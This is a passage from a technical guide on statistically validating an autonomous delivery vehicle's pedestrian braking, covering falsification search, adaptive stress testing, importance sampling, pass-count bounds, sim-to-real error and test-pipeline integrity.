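| 1 | 4 km/h | 1.6 s | +5.62 m | Starts here |
| 2 | 2 km/h | 1.6 s | +5.62 m | Goes back, since nothing improved |
| 3 | 6 km/h | 1.6 s | +5.06 m | Keeps the change |
| 4 | 6 km/h | 1.4 s | +2.84 m | Keeps the change |
| 5 | 8 km/h | 1.4 s | +1.73 m | Keeps the change |
| 6 | 8 km/h | 1.2 s | −0.49 m | Reports a failure |

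In the last run, the pedestrian appeared 13.3 m ahead, and a vehicle whose brakes took effect after 0.4 s would have stopped in 12.2 m. The failure therefore reflects a real weakness in the network. The program couldn't have relied on pass or fail verdicts alone for guidance, because the first five runs all passed.

Optimisation reduces the number of runs only modestly here, because failures fill about 7% of the two ranges and random draws would find one after about 14 runs on average. It helps more when failures are rarer and the robustness value falls steadily as the inputs approach them.

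The value that the search minimises often doesn't decrease steadily towards a failure. In run 2 the pedestrian's speed had no effect on it, so the result gave no indication of how to change the speed. A search can also get stuck at a local minimum, where every small change raises the value although a failure lies further away. Simulated annealing reduces this risk by sometimes accepting a scenario with a higher value. Genetic algorithms keep a population of scenarios and combine the most dangerous ones. Even so, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest of the search space unexplored.

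### Bayesian optimisation

If each run takes minutes or hours, it is worth spending some computing time on choosing the next one. Bayesian optimisation does so in a loop:

1. Run a few scattered scenarios, called seed runs.
2. Fit a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that predicts the result of every untested scenario and how uncertain each prediction is.
3. Use an acquisition function to choose the next scenario. It favours scenarios that look dangerous and scenarios about which the model is unsure.
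4. Run that scenario, add the result to the data and return to step 2 until the budget is gone.

The output is the most dangerous scenario found, together with the fitted model.

Awasthi, Sathyamangalam Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, used Bayesian optimisation to search for failures in a motion planner, the software that chooses a vehicle's path, on a simulated two-lane highway. They varied the vehicle's speed, the speed of the vehicle ahead and the gap between them. They first ran a full grid of 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 scenarios. In 108 of these, either the vehicle left the road or the planner could find no path. Bayesian optimisation typically found the first example of each kind of failure in fewer than 100 runs, including 15 seed runs.

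The choice of acquisition function strongly affected the search results. A greedy function, which favoured scenarios near failures already found, missed one kind of failure in 5 of 10 searches with one safety measure and in 2 of 10 with another. One search by the more balanced method took 472 runs on a grid of 19,800 scenarios with six parameters. Alternating between the two safety measures made the searches shorter and more consistent.

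Awasthi and colleagues conclude that their method is up to a hundred times as efficient as the grid, but finding one failure of each kind does not require running the whole grid. Based on the failure counts in the grid, random draws from it would have found both kinds after about 37 runs on average. In the case with six parameters, they would have taken about 28 runs, fewer than the optimiser's 30 seed runs. The experiment shows that Bayesian optimisation can find these failures, but not that it finds them faster than random sampling. A fairer trial would use a system that fails in one run in ten thousand.

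### Adaptive stress testing

The methods described so far fix the whole scenario before the run starts. Adaptive stress testing instead chooses events step by step, searching for the most likely sequence that ends in a failure. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest reward. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to a prototype that warns aircraft of collisions, and described a version that finds scenarios in which one system fails and another does not. A manufacturer could use that version to compare two releases of its software.

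Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a simulated car that approached a pedestrian crossing at 40 km/h. The method needs a simulator that can reset, advance by one step and report whether a collision has occurred. It also needs a probability model of how pedestrians move and how far sensors err. At every step the learner picks the pedestrian's acceleration and the sensor error, and the simulator returns the outcome and a measure of how unusual the choice was. The learner then receives a reward:

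- 0 if there is a collision;
- a small penalty for each step before that, larger for more unusual actions;
- −10,000 if time runs out without a collision, minus another 1,000 for every metre between car and pedestrian.

The large penalty pushes the learner to cause a collision, and the small ones push it to do so with ordinary behaviour. In the basic version of the method, the penalty for each step comes from the logarithm of its probability, so adding the penalties amounts to multiplying the probabilities. A collision that requires one 1-in-1,000 event therefore scores better than one that requires three independent 1-in-50 events, which have a combined chance of 1 in 125,000.

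The car in this experiment ignored pedestrians until they stepped onto the road, so the learner caused collisions by sending them quickly off the kerb. A neural-network learner found collisions that were more likely to occur than those found by a tree search, and it used fewer simulator steps.

A badly chosen reward can make the search return failures that are of little use. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, observed that adaptive stress testing tends to find collisions nobody could have avoided, and to find the same type repeatedly. They added knowledge about driving to the search and found a wider range of failures.

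Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated an earlier comparison in which a learning method had clearly beaten random testing. They found that the earlier comparison had measured collisions differently for the two methods. Once the random tester could use the simulator's collision sensors, the learning method lost its advantage. On a straight route, the learning method caused 6.15 violations in four hours and the random tester caused 6.2.

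Giamattei and colleagues then built a better learner. It caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on two routes, but fewer than random testing on a third. On that route, it had learned to bring another car near the tested one without touching it, because it was rewarded for closeness.

### Estimating a rare failure rate

Suppose the manufacturer cures the weakness with fast pedestrians, and the new network fails in only 1 of 100,000 hazardous crossings. With plain random sampling, the relative standard error, which is the typical error as a fraction of the true value, depends on the failure probability P and the number of runs N:

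`relative standard error = √((1 − P) / (P × N))`

To estimate a failure probability P with a relative error of 10%, engineers need N = (1 − P) / (0.01 × P) runs. If P is 0.00001, they need about ten million runs and would expect 100 failures. At 10 s per run, a thousand simulators would take about 28 hours, and the manufacturer would have to repeat the work after each software change.

Importance sampling needs fewer runs because it draws dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and then corrects for the exaggeration. Engineers supply the real distribution of scenarios, p(x), and a proposal distribution, q(x), from which the program draws. For each run the program records the verdict and a weight, and it returns the weighted average:

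`estimate = (1/N) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × I(xᵢ)`

I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i failed and 0 if it passed. The ratio p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ) is the likelihood-ratio weight. If the program draws a scenario 500 times as often as it occurs in reality, each failure in that scenario counts as 1/500 of a failure.

In this example, the pedestrian runs in 1 of every 1,000 hazardous crossings, and the network fails in 1% of those. The engineers make half of the simulated pedestrians run:

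| | Running | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real crossings, p | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Share of simulated crossings, q | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight, p / q | 0.002 | 1.998 |
| Simulated runs | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Failures | 100 | 0 |

The estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 20,000 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000, with a relative standard error of about 10%. That takes 20,000 runs instead of ten million. Without the weights, the failure rate would appear to be 100 / 20,000, which is 500 times too high.

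The weights rely on p(x), which comes from traffic data. If pedestrians really run in 3 of every 1,000 crossings, the true failure rate is three times the estimate, and further simulation won't reveal the mistake.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, showed that the approach could work for whole traffic situations. They trained a neural network to decide which dangerous manoeuvres surrounding vehicles should make and when. Almost every moment of driving is harmless, so they removed those moments from the training data, discarding 99.3% of time steps in one experiment. The tested vehicle crashed in about 3 of every 1,000 drives of 400 m, compared with 1.6 in ten million in normal simulated traffic. Applying the weights brought the estimated crash rate back to the normal rate.

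Normal traffic required 190 million drives to reach the same precision as about 91,000 drives in the trained traffic, or some 2,100 times as many. Feng and colleagues also put a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. They needed only 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other, and estimated that normal traffic would require more than 20 million. These figures are still among the most impressive in the field, but they cover only other vehicles' movements and the shape of the road. They don't cover weather or the appearance of pedestrians, on which the delivery vehicle's network depends.

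### A precise estimate that is wrong

Suppose the new network has a second, unsuspected weakness. In 4 of every 100,000 hazardous crossings, it misses a person who is walking at normal speed in clothes that blend into the background. The true failure rate is then 5 in 100,000.

Among 10,000 simulated walkers, engineers would expect 0.4 such failures, so there is a 67% chance of seeing none. In that case they report a rate of 1 in 100,000 with an error of 10%, although the true rate is five times as high. If one such failure appears, its weight of 1.998 adds 10 in 100,000 to the estimate, making it more than twice the true value. The method is still unbiased because these errors average out over many repetitions, but a manufacturer normally runs it once.

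Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) proved in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that the error can be far worse. In their example, a quantity follows the standard bell curve and failures lie beyond a limit on either side, but the engineers know about only one side and centre the proposal there. With a known limit at 4 and an unknown one at −3, the program would almost never draw a value below −3, so the estimate would settle at about 3 in 100,000. The true probability is 44 times as high. The usual diagnostics don't reveal the error, because the samples come from the side the engineers already know about.

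Feng and colleagues ran into a related problem when they let the network they were training choose its own training data. The network produced more and more crashes, but the resulting test environment underestimated the crash rate. They solved this by collecting the data with a separate, fixed strategy.

According to Corso and colleagues' survey, very large weights can be a sign of a poor proposal, and engineers can cap the weights or combine the estimate with one from plain sampling. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) always draw a fixed share of the scenarios from the real distribution, so if that share is one half, no weight can exceed 2.

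The example above nearly follows this rule, but its runs still missed the second weakness. Mixing in real crossings limits how much an unexpected failure can distort the estimate, but it doesn't ensure that the failure will appear in the runs. Dietrich and colleagues therefore also calculate an upper limit that allows for unseen failures. For the 20,000 runs above, the limit is about 9 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. The true rate is below this limit, but the limit is too high to support a claim of 1 in 100,000.

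Arief and colleagues propose estimating an upper bound on the failure rate. They train a classifier on a first batch of runs to draw a boundary around every failure, even if it also encloses some passes, and then estimate the probability that a run falls inside it. The bound is guaranteed only if anything more extreme than a failure is also a failure, which is plausible for shorter warning times but doubtful for changes to the pixels of a coat.

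### Scenarios written by language models

A language model can turn a sentence such as "one car cuts in while another blocks the next lane" into a scenario for a simulator. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) reports that common faults are syntax errors, contradictions and details that are not in the description.

*Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) avoids most of these problems by giving the language model very little freedom. Each scenario lasts up to 60 s and has two hostile cars. Every 10 s, each hostile car gets a target speed and one of eight positions around the tested vehicle. A small language model writes ten scenarios at a time, and an ordinary program discards malformed ones and corrects out-of-range values. A more capable model reads the latest ten results and writes advice for the small one, but only when collisions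 have stopped becoming more frequent or earlier.

The team compared this loop with a genetic algorithm and with a language-model method that gets no feedback from the simulator:

| Method | Runs that ended in a collision | Collisions per simulated hour |
|---|---|---|
| Two language models with feedback | 90.8% | 136 |
| Genetic algorithm | 79.1% | 179 |
| Language model without feedback | 64.0% | Under 46 |

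Which method is better depends on whether runs or simulated hours are scarcer, and there is again no random baseline. It is also unproven that the adviser helps. At the higher of two speed settings, scenarios written with its advice made up 78% of the scenarios and 77% of the collisions. Those written without advice ended in a collision slightly more often (92.6% against 90.8%). Ghazal and colleagues say that they did not isolate the adviser's effect.

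None of these percentages is a failure rate, and engineers can't easily convert them into one. Importance weights require the probability that the generator produces each scenario, and nobody has a convenient formula for that probability when the generator is a language model that changes its output after every batch.

Language models are attractive mainly because they might suggest hazards that engineers forgot, such as a coat printed with bricks. But the strict format that keeps the scenarios valid has fields only for positions and speeds, so this experiment couldn't test whether the models can do this.

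### Unfair collisions and simulator faults

A search program does not distinguish a low robustness value caused by a flaw in the simulator from any other. With the simulator that checks its trigger only every 0.05 s and releases the pedestrian up to 0.56 m late, an optimiser will move towards the warning times with the longest delay and report failures that would not occur on the track. Ghazal and colleagues suspect a similar problem with the genetic algorithm, which in some runs probably put a car right beside the tested one, causing a burst of almost instant collisions that raised the algorithm's hourly score.

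Engineers usually notice such failures when they replay them. Simulator errors that favour the vehicle are harder to notice, and only physical tests can expose them. If the simulated camera never blurs, for example, robustness stays high in scenarios where the real vehicle would fail, so the search moves on to other scenarios.

Other collisions are physically correct but unfair because the vehicle could not have avoided them. Ghazal and colleagues count a collision as avoidable if, at some moment in the last two seconds, the vehicle had 5 m of free space to the side or enough room to brake. By this rule, 40% of their collisions were avoidable when the tested vehicle drove at 60 mph and 80% when it drove at 48 mph, an average of about 60%. They describe the rule as a rough heuristic, and it ignores reaction time. At 40 km/h it requires only 11 m of clear road for braking, but the delivery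 vehicle needs 12.2 m to stop even when everything works. The definition of a hazardous crossing is a better filter because it allows 0.4 s for the brakes to take effect.

Engineers can also prevent some unfair collisions by restricting what the other road users may do. In their survey, Corso and colleagues mention a search that penalises scenarios in which other drivers break traffic rules. The drawback is that real drivers do break these rules, and a vehicle used in a town must be safe around them too.

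### When a search finds nothing

Manufacturers would like to present a search that finds no failures as evidence of safety. In their survey, Corso and colleagues accept this if the search program has adequately explored the possible disturbances, so the dispute is about what counts as adequate exploration.

Even an extensive search can miss failures, for several reasons. The greedy acquisition function overlooked a known kind of failure in 7 of its 20 searches. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, point out that a learner rewarded for likely actions may take only those actions and never cause a failure. In their simulated pedestrian crossing, an algorithm designed for hard exploration problems found collisions where other learning methods failed.

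The oracle may also be at fault. On one route in Giamattei and colleagues' experiment, random testing recorded an average of 9.2 collisions with the vehicle ahead when the program used the simulator's sensors to detect them, and none when it used calculated distances.

A search that finds no failures is evidence that none exist only to the extent that it would have found one if it existed. Suppose engineers think there is a 50% chance that the network has a serious weakness. If the search would detect the weakness half of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability to 33%. If the search would detect it 95% of the time, the probability falls to about 5%.

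The manufacturer can measure this detection rate by running the same search, with the same budget, on versions with known faults, such as the old network that was slow with fast pedestrians. If the search finds the fault in 19 of 20 attempts, then finding no failures in the new network is some evidence that it has no faults of that type, but not that it can handle the brick coat.

The rule for stopping the search also matters. Awasthi and colleagues stopped when they had found an example of each kind of failure, but they knew the kinds from the complete grid. A manufacturer with a complete grid wouldn't need the search. Corso and colleagues' survey describes rules based on coverage, such as stopping when no large gap remains between tested scenarios or when new runs add little coverage. Large gaps are hard to rule out when there are many parameters, and new runs also add little coverage when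 the search program is stuck.

A fixed number of runs is cruder but harder to manipulate, provided the manufacturer sets it in advance and reports every attempt. If a vehicle fails in 1 of 1,000 crossings, a batch of 1,000 random runs has a 37% chance of containing no failure. A manufacturer that tries up to five batches has a 90% chance of getting a failure-free one to submit. An assessor should therefore ask for a stopping rule dated before the first run and the results of every search the manufacturer started.

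## How much a number of passed tests proves

Suppose the manufacturer sets its stopping rule in advance, draws hazardous crossings at random and sees the vehicle pass every one. The passes make a high failure rate implausible, because a vehicle that failed often would probably have failed at least once, but they can't show that the rate is zero.

### The rule of three

If the vehicle fails in a share p of hazardous crossings, it passes n independent ones with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

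`(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n`

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For the target of 1 failure in 1,000, n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2, so the manufacturer needs 2,995 passes. If the vehicle fails once, the manufacturer needs about 4,740 runs in total.

The 95% means that a vehicle that just missed the target would pass the test at most 5% of the time, not that the vehicle has a 95% chance of meeting its target.

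To express the result per hour, engineers multiply by the exposure:

`failures per hour = failures per crossing × crossings per hour`

The target came to 2 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, or SIL 1, assuming one hazardous crossing every 500 hours. In a busier town with one every 50 hours, the same failure rate per crossing would give 2 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour and miss SIL 1. The exposure has to come from traffic data, because simulating a crossing doesn't show how often such crossings happen.

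A simulator that takes 10 s per run can simulate 2,995 crossings in a little over eight hours. The delivery vehicle would have to drive on the road for 1.5 million hours, or about 60 million km at 40 km/h, to encounter that many.

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock of the American research organisation RAND. They started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles (about 440 million km) without a death. According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover that distance, and no known fleet was that large at the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety.

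### Tests that count for less than one

The rule of three assumes that the tests are representative and independent. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) defines the quantity the rule bounds as the probability of failure in a randomly drawn scenario, where each scenario is as likely to be drawn as it is to occur in the real world. Tests on deliberately chosen scenarios don't measure this probability unless engineers reweight the results, as in importance sampling.

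The number of faults a team has repaired does not show how reliable the software is. Zhao and colleagues cite an old study of large IBM software systems, in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation on average. A team could repair hundreds of such faults and hardly change the failure rate.

Tests in a simulator can easily depend on one another. Suppose the vehicle passes 3,000 crossings in which 300 pedestrian figures appear ten times each. For failures that depend only on what the pedestrian looks like, the manufacturer has only 300 independent tests, and the bound is 1% instead of 0.1%. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) describes a simulated benchmark for industrial robots that has a similar problem, because each job starts from the state that earlier jobs left behind. The paper advises counting whole runs or allowing for the dependence between jobs.

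Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, examined what a cautious assessor should conclude when the tests may not be independent. In one example, the assessor starts out 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. Passed tests raise the assessor's confidence at first, but after enough of them, further passes lower it. A very long perfect record could come from a safe system, but it could also come from tests that are too easy or an oracle that overlooks failures. In some cases, the assessor would be more confident after a few failures than after none.

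### Adding the simulator's error

Even 2,995 perfect passes bound only the failure rate in simulation. Every real failure either also occurs in simulation or is a false pass, so:

`real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + false-pass rate`

The false-pass rate here is the share of all crossings that the vehicle passes in simulation and fails in reality. The manufacturer's only direct evidence about it is the 60 paired runs, which contained no false pass. The rule of three applies to both terms:

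| Simulated passes | Paired runs without a false pass | Bound on simulated failures | Bound on false passes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 60 | 0.10% | 4.87% | 4.97% |
| 1,000,000 | 60 | 0.0003% | 4.87% | 4.87% |
| 2,995 | 600 | 0.10% | 0.50% | 0.60% |

The manufacturer can therefore claim a real failure rate of at most about 5%, which is 50 times its target. Running a million simulations instead of 2,995 would lower this limit by only a tenth of a percentage point. The claim also covers only crossings that the track equipment can reproduce, because the 60 pairs came from those.

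Each of the two bounds may be wrong 5% of the time, so their sum holds with at least 90% confidence. The sum is pessimistic because combining several such bounds compounds their pessimism, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out.

The manufacturer can tighten the bound slightly by dividing the permitted error unequally. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar two-part interval for robot arms and assigns about 90% of the permitted error to the paired part, where data are scarce. Here, that split gives 3.93% + 0.15%, or about 4.1%, with the same joint confidence.

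### Does simulation save any physical tests?

The vehicle passed all 60 track runs. By the rule of three, these alone bound the real failure rate at 4.9% with 95% confidence. After adding 2,995 simulated passes, the manufacturer has a slightly worse bound and less confidence in it. A sceptic can turn this into a general objection:

1. A simulated pass is evidence about the road only to the extent that false passes are rare.
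2. Only paired runs can show how rare they are.
3. Showing that they occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 crossings takes about 3,000 paired runs.
4. Every paired run includes a physical test, which is direct evidence about the vehicle.

By the time the simulator has earned enough trust, then, the manufacturer has already carried out enough physical tests to do without it.

The arithmetic is correct, and the manufacturer would need slightly more track runs with the simulator than the 2,995 that suffice without it. To bring the sum down to 0.1%, the manufacturer could combine 29,956 simulated passes (a bound of 0.01%) with 3,328 paired runs (0.09%). At 10 to 15 minutes each, the track runs would take 555 to 832 hours. Premises 1 and 4 are hard to dispute. The replies mostly challenge the other two, or accept the conclusion and settle for a smaller claim.

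### Comparing margins instead of verdicts

The two robustness values from a paired run contain more information than the two verdicts, because their difference shows how wrong the simulator was.

Suppose that in the 60 pairs the real vehicle had 0.3 m less to spare than the simulated one on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 m (invented figures). If the differences follow a bell curve, standard tables give the factor for a limit that at most 0.09% of crossings exceed, with 95% confidence. For 60 measurements it is about 3.73:

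`limit = 0.3 + 3.73 × 0.4 ≈ 1.8 m`

The manufacturer now counts a simulated run as a pass only if the vehicle stops at least 1.8 m short of the pedestrian. If 29,956 random crossings all pass, the sum is 0.01% + 0.09% = 0.1%. The manufacturer then meets the target with 60 track runs instead of 3,328, again with at least 90% joint confidence.

The 12.5 m scenario no longer passes under the stricter criterion. The manufacturer would have to either lower the speed near parked vans, or limit the claim at 40 km/h to pedestrians who appear at least 14 m ahead and test the closer crossings on the track.

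The weak point is the assumption that the differences follow a bell curve, because 60 measurements provide little evidence about what happens once in a thousand crossings. The whole reduction in the number of tests depends on this assumption. Without any assumption about the curve's shape, the manufacturer can say only that at most 4.9% of crossings have a difference larger than the largest of the 60, the same figure as before.

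That assumption may be reasonable for tyres and brakes, whose effects vary gradually, but is a poor one for detection. When the real network misses a pedestrian whom it detects in simulation, the difference jumps to many metres. If this happens with 1 pedestrian in 500, there is an 89% chance that none of the 60 pairs includes such a miss.

Graded scores have reduced the amount of testing needed in robotics experiments. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which drew on over 4,500 hardware runs, reports up to 50% less evaluation effort than with pass/fail results. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), establishing a difference between robot controllers takes 80 pass/fail trials but only 18 trials with a continuous score. These experiments compared average performance, so graded scores are unlikely to reduce testing as much for rare failures.

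### Control variates

A control variate is a cheap measurement that tends to rise and fall with an expensive one. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use simulated results in this way to estimate a real average, such as the average distance to the nearest vehicle. If the simulated results in the paired runs are better than in a large number of extra simulated runs, the pairs were probably an easy sample, and the method lowers the estimate:

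`estimate = real average − β × (simulated average in pairs − simulated average in extra runs)`

The factor β sets the strength of the correction. With the best choice of β, n pairs and k extra simulated runs, the variance of the estimate shrinks to this fraction of its value without simulation:

`1 − ρ² × k / (k + n)`

Here ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. For 60 pairs and 2,995 extra runs, the formula gives:

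| Correlation | Number of physical runs that would be equally precise without simulation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 79 |
| 0.9 | 291 |
| 0.99 | 1,533 |

Luo and colleagues tested the method on real drives paired with their simulator reconstructions. For the distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections, the correlation was 0.995 and the variance fell by 82.9%, so 138 pairs were as informative as 807 real drives. For a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07 and the variance fell by 0.3%. A learned correction raised the correlation to 0.62, and 145 real tests could then be as informative as 200.

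Badithela and colleagues object that Sim2Val estimates its variance from the same small sample, so its intervals may be too narrow. In their trials, the intervals sometimes became less reliable as they added simulations. Their method, SureSim, is valid for small samples but saves fewer hardware trials. It replaced 20 to 25% of them when the correlation was between about 0.6 and 0.7, and none when it was close to zero.

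Pairing is often impractical because engineers may be unable to reproduce the exact conditions of a real test. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) instead train a network to predict real results from other data, such as tests in another country or of earlier software versions. Only data from the intended conditions enter the final estimate, so a biased prediction doesn't bias the result. Using American data to assess a driving system in Germany reduced the variance of the estimate by 15 to 20%. Adding results from five earlier versions reduced it by 38.4%, although that experiment used a detailed simulation in place of real tests.

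In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, Chen and Weng (2026) use simulators to guide bets on each real result before it arrives. Only the real results settle the bets, so a bad simulator widens the interval but doesn't make it invalid. Their intervals were 52% narrower on average than those of other methods, and 32% narrower with 30 real runs or fewer.

These methods all estimate averages, and a vehicle can average a comfortable 4 m margin yet still collide in one of every hundred crossings. If engineers use pass/fail verdicts instead and the vehicle passes every run, the verdicts don't vary, so they can't be correlated with anything.

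Under Chen and Weng's betting rules, even a perfect simulator can't improve on the rule of three when every test passes. A bettor starts with one unit of money, bets against a proposed failure rate p, and rejects that rate with 95% confidence if the money reaches 20 units. The largest permitted bet multiplies the money by 1 / (1 − p) after each pass, so 60 passes can reject only rates above 4.9%.

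### Prior knowledge and smaller claims

Engineers usually know something about a vehicle before they test it. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, combine such knowledge with test results while assuming as little as possible. The assessor states only a prior confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal ε. The method then takes the least favourable distribution that fits this statement. After n passes, confidence in the weaker claim that the failure rate is at most p is:

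`θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]`

For the delivery vehicle, let ε be 1 in 10,000 and p the target of 1 in 1,000:

| Prior confidence in the ambitious goal | Passes needed for 95% confidence in the target |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

A strong prior reduces the 2,995 tests by nearly three quarters, but an assessor who starts at 50% confidence needs more tests than the rule of three requires. "Confidence" here instead means the assessor's degree of belief that the claim is true.

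The 90% needs justification. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest simple backup systems, which engineers can verify by conventional methods, unlike a neural network. The best reason to doubt premise 2 is that prior knowledge may be easier to justify for parts of the simulator, since engineers can check the braking equations, the code and the calibration without any paired runs.

Nobody has yet turned such checks into an accepted figure for the false-pass rate. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave this to future work. They also warn against declaring a simulator accurate because its failure rate matches that of a small real sample. When failures are rare, a small sample usually contains none, so an over-optimistic simulator will match it perfectly.

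The manufacturer can also report only that the vehicle fails in at most 5% of the crossings the manufacturer's track can reproduce, and present the simulations as a search for faults. This weaker claim is honest but falls far short of the target.

A more useful compromise is to split the claim into braking and detection. Simulation with a margin of 1.8 m could support the braking part, where errors vary gradually. For detection, engineers could use recordings of real pedestrians, which don't require a test track. The objection therefore holds if simulation has to support the whole claim, but it is much weaker if simulation supports only the braking part.

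### Tuning the vehicle to the tests

All these bounds assume that the tests had no influence on the vehicle. In practice, engineers test, repair what failed and test again.

Suppose the network fails in 1% of crossings. In a batch of 2,995 it fails about 30 times, and the engineers add those 30 crossings to the training data and retrain it until it passes them all. In the worst case, the network has only memorised them and still fails in about 1% of other crossings. The manufacturer's 2,995 passes now appear to show a failure rate of at most 0.1%, when the real rate is about ten times that. *Testing predictive automated driving systems* (2022) notes that this overfitting to the test suite can happen with any test method if developers know the conditions in advance, including tests on a track or in real traffic.

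A held-out set of crossings, which the developers never see, guards against this. Testing on only 300 new crossings gives a 95% chance of exposing the network that memorised its 30 failures. But once engineers have used the results to change the network, the set is no longer held out. It is safest to draw a new random sample after every change, which takes about eight hours of simulation for 2,995 crossings.

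Even with a fresh sample for each release, a release that misses the target can pass by chance. If ten successive releases each just missed the target, there would be a 40% chance that at least one of them passed its own batch of 2,995 tests. To keep that chance below 5%, the manufacturer would have to test each release at 99.5% confidence, which takes 5,296 passes. Checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they look favourable causes a similar error. Chen and Weng's intervals remain valid however often engineers check, but they don't protect against tuning.

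The manufacturer also can't use new crossings from the same simulator to detect whether the network has adapted to that simulator, for instance to how it draws outlines. Detecting this requires new paired runs, but the manufacturer will be tempted to reuse the old ones, arguing that the new version is surely no worse.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues calculated how much an old version's driving record helps to show that a new version is safe. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to show with 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver. An assessor who is 99% sure that the new version is no worse still needs it to drive a further 19 million miles, while one who is only 80% sure needs 170 million, more than the old version needed.

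## Trust in the automated test toolchain

The sixth premise of the safety argument is that the tools worked correctly and that the tested version is the one on sale. Nobody watches the 2,995 simulated crossings, so engineers rely on the results the toolchain reports. They investigate reported failures and find any that are wrong, but they have no reason to check a test that was wrongly reported as passed.

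### How a collision becomes a recorded pass

An automated pipeline takes each test through eight steps. Suppose the delivery vehicle's network is slow in the 12.5 m scenario, so the vehicle overruns the pedestrian's line by 0.77 m. Any one of these errors would still produce a pass:

| Step | Error | Check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A typing error turns d(t) > 0 into d(t) > −1 | A second engineer compares the formula with the approved requirement |
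| Scenario selection | The generator rounds 12.5 m up to 15 m but keeps the old label | A program reads the scenario file back and compares it with the test case |
| Configuration | The speed setting fails to load, and the simulator uses its default of 30 km/h | A program compares the logged speed with the specified one |
| Execution | The simulator crashes after 1 s, when the vehicle is still 2.4 m short of the line | The oracle rejects any log shorter than the required 3 s |
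| Verdict | The oracle measures from the vehicle's centre, 2 m behind the bumper, and gets +1.23 m | Engineers run the oracle on recorded collisions |
| Storage | A later run with other settings passes and overwrites the failure | The database accepts only additions, and a program compares runs started with runs stored |
| Report | The program counts failures marked "fail", but the oracle wrote "FAIL" | A second program recounts passes, failures and missing verdicts from the raw records |
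| Link to the safety case | The link leads to results for another version of the network | A program compares the fingerprint of the tested file with that of the file for release |

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from a file's contents. In practice, any change to the file changes the code.

Engineers can also test the whole pipeline by sending a known failure through it. For example, if they substitute a network that never detects anybody, the final report should show many collisions. This test exposes errors that affect every run, such as the misplaced measuring point, but it may miss a crash that happens once in a thousand runs.

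Some errors may be deliberate. Singh and colleagues' threat model covers attacks on the test apparatus and its evidence, as well as harm that spreads beyond a test. A fingerprint stored beside the results offers little protection against someone who can replace both, so the manufacturer should keep a signed copy elsewhere.

### Exchanging parts between simulators

The Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI) is one of three interface standards that help engineers assemble a simulator from parts made by different suppliers. It covers individual models. A supplier packs a model into a ZIP file with a description of its variables and its compiled or source code. Another company's simulator can then run the model through standard function calls. The Modelica Association's *Functional Mock-up Interface Specification* counts more than 230 tools that support the format.

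In FMI co-simulation, each model normally runs independently between fixed communication points and exchanges data only at those points, so information that passes through a model arrives late. The standard explicitly excludes the algorithm that controls the exchange, so each simulator's developers choose their own.

Suppose two simulators comply with FMI and run the same models, but use different communication steps. In both, the signal that a pedestrian has appeared passes through three models before the brakes respond, and each model adds a delay of one step. With steps of 0.01 s, the vehicle travels 0.33 m further than in the ideal calculation and stops less than a centimetre short of the pedestrian. With steps of 0.02 s, it travels 0.67 m further and hits them.

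According to prostep ivip's *Fact Sheet*, a System Structure and Parameterization (SSP) package contains connected models with their parameters and other resources. An assessor could use it to see that the brake model was set to a deceleration of 10 m/s², but would need track data to know that the real vehicle can reach only 8 m/s².

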